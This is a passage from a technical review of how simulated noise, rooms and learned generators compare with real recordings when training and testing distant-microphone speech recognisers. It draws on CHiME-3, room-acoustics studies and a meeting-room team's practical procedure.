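The relative gains show a different fault. The table gives development results for five methods of beamforming, which combines several microphones to favour sound from the talker. The older recogniser was retrained on the output of each method.

| Beamforming method | WER, real (%) | WER, simulated (%) | Gain, real (%) | Gain, simulated (%) |
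|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 18.70 | 18.71 | | |
| MVDR | 18.20 | 10.78 | 3 | 42 |
| Delay-and-sum | 12.43 | 14.52 | 34 | 22 |
| Delay-and-sum, Zelinski filter | 14.29 | 15.25 | 24 | 18 |
| Delay-and-sum, Simmer filter | 12.75 | 14.14 | 32 | 24 |
| Multichannel alignment | 10.72 | 12.50 | 43 | 33 |

A team that chose by simulated WER would pick MVDR (minimum variance distortionless response), which hardly helped on real speech. MVDR suppresses as much sound as it can without changing sound from the talker's direction. In the simulation, all the speech comes from exactly that direction. In real recordings, early reflections shift the apparent direction by different amounts at different frequencies, so the beamformer cancels part of the speech. Multichannel alignment avoids this by estimating the differences between microphones from the recording itself. If MVDR had not been an option,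 the team would have picked the best method from the simulated results, although the simulation understated how much each of the remaining methods helped.

Methods for removing echo, by contrast, improved recognition of real speech. They made little difference to recognition of simulated speech, or worsened it, because the simulation contained no echo to remove.

Techniques that don't depend on reflections transferred well between simulated and real speech. Replacing a simple neural network with a more elaborate one lowered WER from 23.05% to 18.47% on real test speech and from 16.68% to 12.81% on simulated test speech, relative reductions of 20% and 23%. In at least one exception, adding features that a small neural network had learned to extract improved recognition of simulated speech but not of real speech, and Vincent and colleagues could not explain why. The paired test is therefore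 worth repeating for each new kind of technique.

The missing reflections did little harm when simulated speech was used for training. The CHiME-3 training set has 1,600 real and 7,138 simulated sentences. When one contest entrant dropped the real ones, WER on real speech rose by only 3% relative on the development set and 4% on the test set. Vincent and colleagues think most of that increase came from having less data. The meeting-room team may see a larger increase, because the simulated CHiME-3 sentences copied SNRs and talker movements from real recordings on the same tablet and used noise from the same four kinds of place.

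### Environments missing from training

Vincent and colleagues also measured the effect of leaving the target environment out of training. They compared training on three of the four environments with training on an equally large mixture of all four.

| Test environment | WER, environment left out (%) | WER, all four in training (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bus | 35.50 | 32.75 |
| Café | 20.92 | 19.41 |
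| Pedestrian area | 15.66 | 13.45 |
| Street | 12.94 | 12.40 |

They conclude that only the bus made a clear difference. Their significance tests slightly favor this conclusion because they compare leaving out one environment with leaving out another, not with training on the full mixture. For example, leaving out the café raised WER in the pedestrian area to 15.45%, almost as much as leaving out the pedestrian area itself. A cautious reading is that an unfamiliar environment raised WER by between half a percentage point and three points.

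Training on one environment alone raised the WER much more. A recogniser trained only on bus recordings averaged a WER of 30.78% over the four environments, compared with 24.34% for one trained on an equally small mixture. Even on buses, its WER was 45.56%, higher than the 40.31% of a recogniser trained only on street recordings.

Predicting from the noise alone which recordings will help would avoid a lot of training. To test whether this is possible, Vincent and colleagues fitted a statistical model to eight minutes of each background recording and calculated the probability it assigned to the noise in other recordings. These scores had no useful relationship with WER. The models fitted to pedestrian areas gave bus noise the worst score of any pairing, yet the recogniser trained on pedestrian-area data had a slightly lower WER on bus data than the one trained on bus data (43.86% against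 45.56%).

This seems to conflict with the image experiments, in which similarity between corruptions predicted errors. Those experiments measured similarity with a trained network, whereas the noise scores used general-purpose sound features that may not capture what affects a recogniser's accuracy. Four environments are too few to settle the question. Until someone finds a better score, the reliable way to compare two noise collections is to train a recogniser with each.

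### A paired test with echo

CHiME-3 has plenty of noise but little reverberation, so it is a poor test of room simulators. Ravanelli, Svaizer and Omologo (2017), in *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition*, tested them in an apartment living room with an RT60 of about 0.75 seconds. Four people read 272 sentences there and again in a studio. At each place where a reader had stood or sat, the researchers measured an RIR with a loudspeaker facing the same way as the reader. They made two simulated versions of the studio speech, one with the measured RIRs and one with RIRs that the image method computed from the true room size, positions and RT60.

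A neural network trained on speech convolved with a measured RIR had a WER of 12.0% on the real recordings, 13.2% on speech simulated with measured RIRs and 15.3% on speech simulated with the image method. Simulation with measured RIRs also accurately predicted the gains from using several microphones. Delay-and-sum beamforming lowered WER by 11% relative on the real recordings and 12% on the simulated speech. Choosing the best of five microphones for each sentence, which requires knowing the correct transcript, lowered it by 40% and 42%, respectively. Convolution with an accurate RIR evidently reproduces most of the effect of a quiet room on speech.

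When Ravanelli and colleagues trained with an image-method RIR instead, WER on real speech rose from 12.0% to 16.3%. This increase looks much larger than the small one for the image method in the section on room accuracy. A likely reason is that they altered the whole training set with a single RIR, so the recogniser could adapt to its peculiarities. A recogniser has less opportunity to do so when the generator draws from thousands of rooms.

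### Simulated rooms as a test set

A team that can't record in many rooms might want to test in simulated ones. The FFASR benchmark, which Saini and colleagues published in September 2026, is designed for this. Its nine conditions share the same talkers and sentences, and each changes mainly one acoustic factor, so a difference in WER suggests which factor caused it. The table gives the mean WER over the 15 leading systems.

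| Condition | Talker still, WER (%) | Talker moving, WER (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Near the microphone, no echo | 4.4 | |
| Room, SNR of 14 decibels or more | 10.1 | 11.5 |
| Room, SNR of 8 to 12 decibels | 20.5 | 23.2 |
| Room, SNR of 6 decibels or less | 41.3 | 43.5 |

Movement added between one and three points. The increase was largest at middle noise levels, perhaps because loud noise already causes most of the errors that movement would. Saini and colleagues had expected it to grow with the noise. The still and moving scenes don't correspond exactly, so the differences are approximate. People in meetings mostly sit still, so simulating movement is a lower priority for the team than other work.

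As part of the benchmark, the researchers checked its hybrid simulator by measuring 44 RIRs in an office, in three states with RT60s of roughly 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 seconds, and simulating a counterpart for each. The leading systems averaged 29.0% WER with the measured RIRs and 27.7% with the simulated ones. The mean absolute difference was 1.7 points. The researchers describe the differences as roughly centred on zero, but their 95% interval for the average difference, 0.7 to 1.9 points, indicates that the measured office was slightly harder.

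Even so, the simulated office would be a good guide for choosing a recogniser, because the published standard deviations imply a correlation of about 0.98 between the two WERs across the 15 systems. Outside this leading group, the two WERs sometimes differed much more, by up to 12.7 points for systems that Saini and colleagues call brittle. In such systems, a small difference between RIRs can apparently cause a large difference in WER.

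All of this evidence comes from one office, and most of it comes from Treble, the simulator's maker. The "measured" condition is also partly simulated, because it combines real room impulse responses with speech recorded in an echo-free chamber. Comparing the simulator with it shows how well the simulator imitates the room, but not whether people talk differently there.

In a harder test, the 2025 study by Götz and colleagues, also from Treble, examined whether a simulation can predict which of 72 pairs of talker and microphone positions will be difficult for echo removal or distance estimation. The wave solver's scores correlated with the measured ones at 0.73 to 0.92, far better than those of a ray tracer with a crude loudspeaker model (see the section on room accuracy). Treble's own ray-based simulator is a fairer comparison because it used a detailed loudspeaker pattern and the same surface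 data, and its correlations were 0.57 to 0.77. Accurate physics therefore seems to help in testing, though by less than the first comparison suggests.

Every simulator in that study used a detailed model of the room, including the furniture, and the researchers had measured the wall absorbers in a laboratory. The meeting-room team has no such models of its customers' rooms. It can use a simulated test to learn how a recogniser performs across a range of plausible rooms, but not to predict the WER a particular customer will see.

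### A procedure without target data

A team with no recordings from the target conditions can still learn a good deal before release. The following procedure combines the methods above with lessons from earlier sections.

1. **Set aside the tests before training.** Keep some talkers, noise recordings and rooms out of the generator entirely. Write down what the team believes about the target, such as room sizes and distances, so that nobody adjusts these beliefs later to suit the results.

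2. **Hold out whole families of corruption.** Sort the corruptions into families, for example steady noise, competing voices, echo and telephone faults. Train one recogniser without each family and test it on the missing one. The rise in WER, compared with training on everything, gives a rough idea of what an unforeseen corruption could do. Remove close relatives of the missing family too.

3. **Find a real proxy.** Choose public recordings that resemble the target but played no part in training. AMI is the obvious choice for meetings. VOiCES is a useful companion because its speech is read, not conversational. If the generator helps on VOiCES but not on AMI, the remaining problem is probably overlap or conversational wording, not the room. A large pretrained recogniser may already have trained on these public collections, so add some new recordings from the team's own office.

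4. **Make paired recordings.** Record a colleague with a headset and the table microphone at the same time, then simulate the table microphone from the headset signal. Both versions contain the same performance, which removes the differences between two readings that complicated CHiME-3. The room should be fairly quiet, because the close microphone in CHiME-3 also picked up background noise, breaths and pops. Compare relative gains as well as WER.

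5. **Compare the echo.** Programs exist that estimate RT60 from speech alone. *Adaptive Data Augmentation with NaturalSpeech3 for Far-field Speaker Verification* (2025) uses one to compare real distant speech with a synthetic imitation. Very different averages indicate a faulty setting. Similar averages are only mildly reassuring, because two rooms can share an RT60 and still differ in other ways.

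6. **Train with several seeds.** If WER varies between identical runs with a standard deviation s, the difference between the averages of two recipes, each run n times, has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If the standard deviation across runs, s, is 0.5 points and each recipe is run five times, the standard error of the difference is 0.32 points, and a difference below about 0.7 points could easily be chance. A team that can run each recipe only once should ignore differences that small.

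7. **Keep half of the proxy for the end.** Choose the recipe on one half and report the WER on the other. Divide the recordings by room and talker so that neither half contains a voice or room from the other.

The held-out families and the real proxy complement each other. The families can cover conditions for which no real recordings exist, but any mistake in the generator affects them too. The proxy doesn't have this problem, but it represents only the places where somebody happened to record.

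When the real and simulated results disagree, the pattern of differences often suggests a cause. The causes below are likely but not certain, and several can occur together.

| Symptom | Likely mismatch | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A beamformer helps greatly on simulated speech and hardly at all on real speech | Missing reflections or idealised microphones | Add room responses, preferably measured on the device |
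| Echo removal helps on real speech but not on simulated speech | Simulated rooms too dry | Measure the RT60 of the generated RIRs and reduce the absorption |
| Real and simulated WER agree for some talkers but not for others | People speak differently in the real conditions | Record more people talking in noise |
| WER rises sharply for one noise when it is absent from training | No similar noise in the rest of the collection | Add several related kinds of noise |
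| Results improve on replayed read speech but not on real meetings | Wording, interruptions or overlapping talk | Use conversational source speech |
| WER exceeds 100%, with many inserted words | Invented text during noise without speech | Add noise-only training clips with empty transcripts |
| Only small or heavily compressed recognisers show a large gap | Brittle recogniser, with a simulator that may be adequate | Try a sturdier recogniser before changing the simulator |
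| Training on real speech alone beats real plus simulated speech | A processing step affects the two kinds of speech differently | Repeat the comparison without that step |

The last symptom appeared in CHiME-3, where one team got better results on real speech after MVDR beamforming when it left out the simulated training data, although simulated data helped nearly every other team.

### Noise and rooms from a few minutes of target audio

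If a customer sends the team ten minutes of a meeting without a transcript, the easiest way to use the recording is to extract noise from the pauses and add it to clean speech. *Towards Lightweight Adaptation of Speech Enhancement Models in Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a variation for programs that clean up speech. The method runs target recordings through an existing program, treats the output as clean speech, and adds noise from the same place at a random SNR.

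Extracted noise works less well when the channel also distorts the voice. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Noise-robust Speech Recognition with 10 Minutes Unparalleled In-domain Data*, used telephone conversations that other researchers had replayed over a two-way radio. Training on the clean conversations gave a WER of 93.4% on the radio speech. Adding noise cut from all 44 hours of the radio recordings lowered it only to 68.0%, while training on the real radio speech gave 49.5%.

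The customer's audio also contains information about the room. Ratnarajah, Ananthabhotla and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Improved Room Impulse Response Estimation for Speech Recognition*, trained a network to estimate the first quarter-second of an RIR from one second of echoing speech. They applied it to 2,000 snippets (about 33 minutes) from AMI's distant microphone and convolved the headset recordings with the estimates. WER on the distant microphone fell from 64.2% to 54.0%, while an earlier estimator, FiNS, gave 60.9%.

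That gain is less impressive beside the results of Tang and colleagues in the section on room accuracy. They also started from 64.2% on AMI and reached 48.4% with image-method rooms that used no audio from the meetings. The matching baseline suggests the same set-up, though some details could differ. The estimation network had learned from speech without noise or overlapping talkers, so its estimates from real meetings may have been poor. A team should compare estimated RIRs with those from random rooms before relying on the estimates.

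Newer estimators are more accurate. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MEAN-RIR*, estimate RIRs from echoing speech, a panoramic photograph of the room and a written description that another model produces from the photograph. Their average error in RT60 was 40 milliseconds, compared with 76 for FiNS, which uses sound alone. When they used the estimated RIRs to train a recogniser, WER on AMI's distant microphone fell from 58.7% to 54.8%.

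This result doesn't show that the method can reproduce a particular meeting room. The AMI recordings have no panoramas, so the RIRs in the recognition test came from unrelated synthetic rooms. In effect, Chen and colleagues tested another collection of generic rooms, which they did not compare with the image method. They also trained and tested the estimator on synthetic rooms without noise.

In *Gencho*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) tested their method on clean speech convolved with measured RIRs from more than 50 unfamiliar environments. From five seconds of sound, it estimated RT60 with an average error of 13.6%, against 52.3% for the original FiNS. Most of that improvement came from repairs to FiNS, which reduced its error to 14.2%. The new method was worse at estimating the balance of direct and reflected sound, with an average error of 4.0 decibels against 2.3 for the repaired FiNS.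 This balance depends on how far away the talker is, so the team could measure the distance and set the balance by hand. They did not report a recognition test with these results.

### Learned generators

A learned generator goes further and imitates the whole corruption from examples, without separate models of noise and rooms. Hsu, Zhang and Glass (2017), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Robust Speech Recognition via Variational Autoencoder-Based Data Augmentation*, trained a network to compress each fifth of a second of speech into 64 numbers, z, and to reconstruct the speech from them. Averaging z over a whole recording largely cancels the changing speech sounds. The average, μ, mainly describes what stays constant, such as the voice, the microphone and the noise. To make a clean recording sound like a target recording, they replaced one average with the other:

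$$z' = z - \mu_{\text{clean}} + \mu_{\text{target}}$$

The study used 7,138 clean sentences with transcripts and 1,600 real noisy sentences from CHiME-4 without transcripts. The noisy sentences probably amount to a few hours of target speech, far more than the customer's ten minutes.

| Training speech | WER, clean (%) | WER, noisy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original clean speech | 19.04 | 87.80 |
| Averages swapped between clean recordings | 20.03 | 67.12 |
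| Averages from noisy target recordings | 26.31 | 57.66 |
| The same, plus the original clean speech | 19.88 | 55.72 |
| Random changes to the averages | 20.01 | 53.06 |

The random changes varied the averages most in directions where the clean and noisy recordings already differed. These changes worked better than copying the target, which again suggests that broad coverage helps more than a close match. Copying the target also harmed recognition of clean speech until Hsu and colleagues put the original recordings back into the training data.

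Ordinary simulation did far better on the same development sentences. The neural recogniser in the CHiME-3 comparison, trained mostly on clean speech mixed with recorded noise, had a WER of 16.13%. It was probably stronger, its training data included some transcribed real speech, and its builders had hours of background noise. But these advantages are unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 37 points, so the early learned generator was probably a poor substitute for adding real noise.

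Later generators needed less audio. In the radio study, Chen and colleagues trained one network to alter clean speech and a second to distinguish the result from real radio speech, so that each improved the other. Another term in the training loss kept the words recognisable. With ten minutes of untranscribed radio speech, WER fell to 63.0%, or 60.7% when the recogniser also trained on clean copies. In a simpler set-up, two minutes of radio speech gave most of the benefit, with a WER of 87.2% for one minute, 74.2% for two and 72.4% for ten. *Study of GANs for Noisy Speech Simulation from Clean Speech* (2023) applies the same kind of generator to several types of noise, using about three minutes each of clean and noisy speech.

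*DENT-DDSP* (Guo, Chen and Chng, 2022) needed only ten seconds of the same radio speech, because the kind of distortion was built into its generator. The generator consists of an overdrive effect, a compressor, an equaliser and filtered noise, with about 2,000 adjustable parameters, compared with 14 million in the previous generator. Training a recogniser on its output gave a WER of 66.4%. Varying the noise level by 2 decibels in either direction lowered this to 58.6%, close to the 55.9% from training on real radio speech. The true gap is probably wider, because only the recogniser trained on simulated speech also had the benefit of training on clean copies.

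The ten seconds must include both the clean speech and the same speech after transmission. A recording of a customer's meeting can't provide both, but the team can get them by playing a clean recording through the customer's telephone line. If the generator uses familiar audio effects, its builders can also inspect each setting and widen its range afterwards.

*Universal Robust Speech Adaptation for Cross-Domain Speech Recognition and Enhancement* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses separate networks to describe the noise and the channel of a target recording, then generates speech with both. It also varies these descriptions randomly to cover conditions near the target. Recognition improved by 16% relative on tests that combined noise with an unfamiliar channel.

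Before training a generator on the customer's ten minutes of audio, the team should consider transcribing it and using it as a test set. At 150 words a minute, the audio contains about 1,500 words. If the recogniser gets 30% of the words wrong, the 95% margin of error is at least 2.3 percentage points, and larger in practice because errors cluster. The test would be too imprecise to choose between two noise collections, but it would show if a generator had left out the room's echo.
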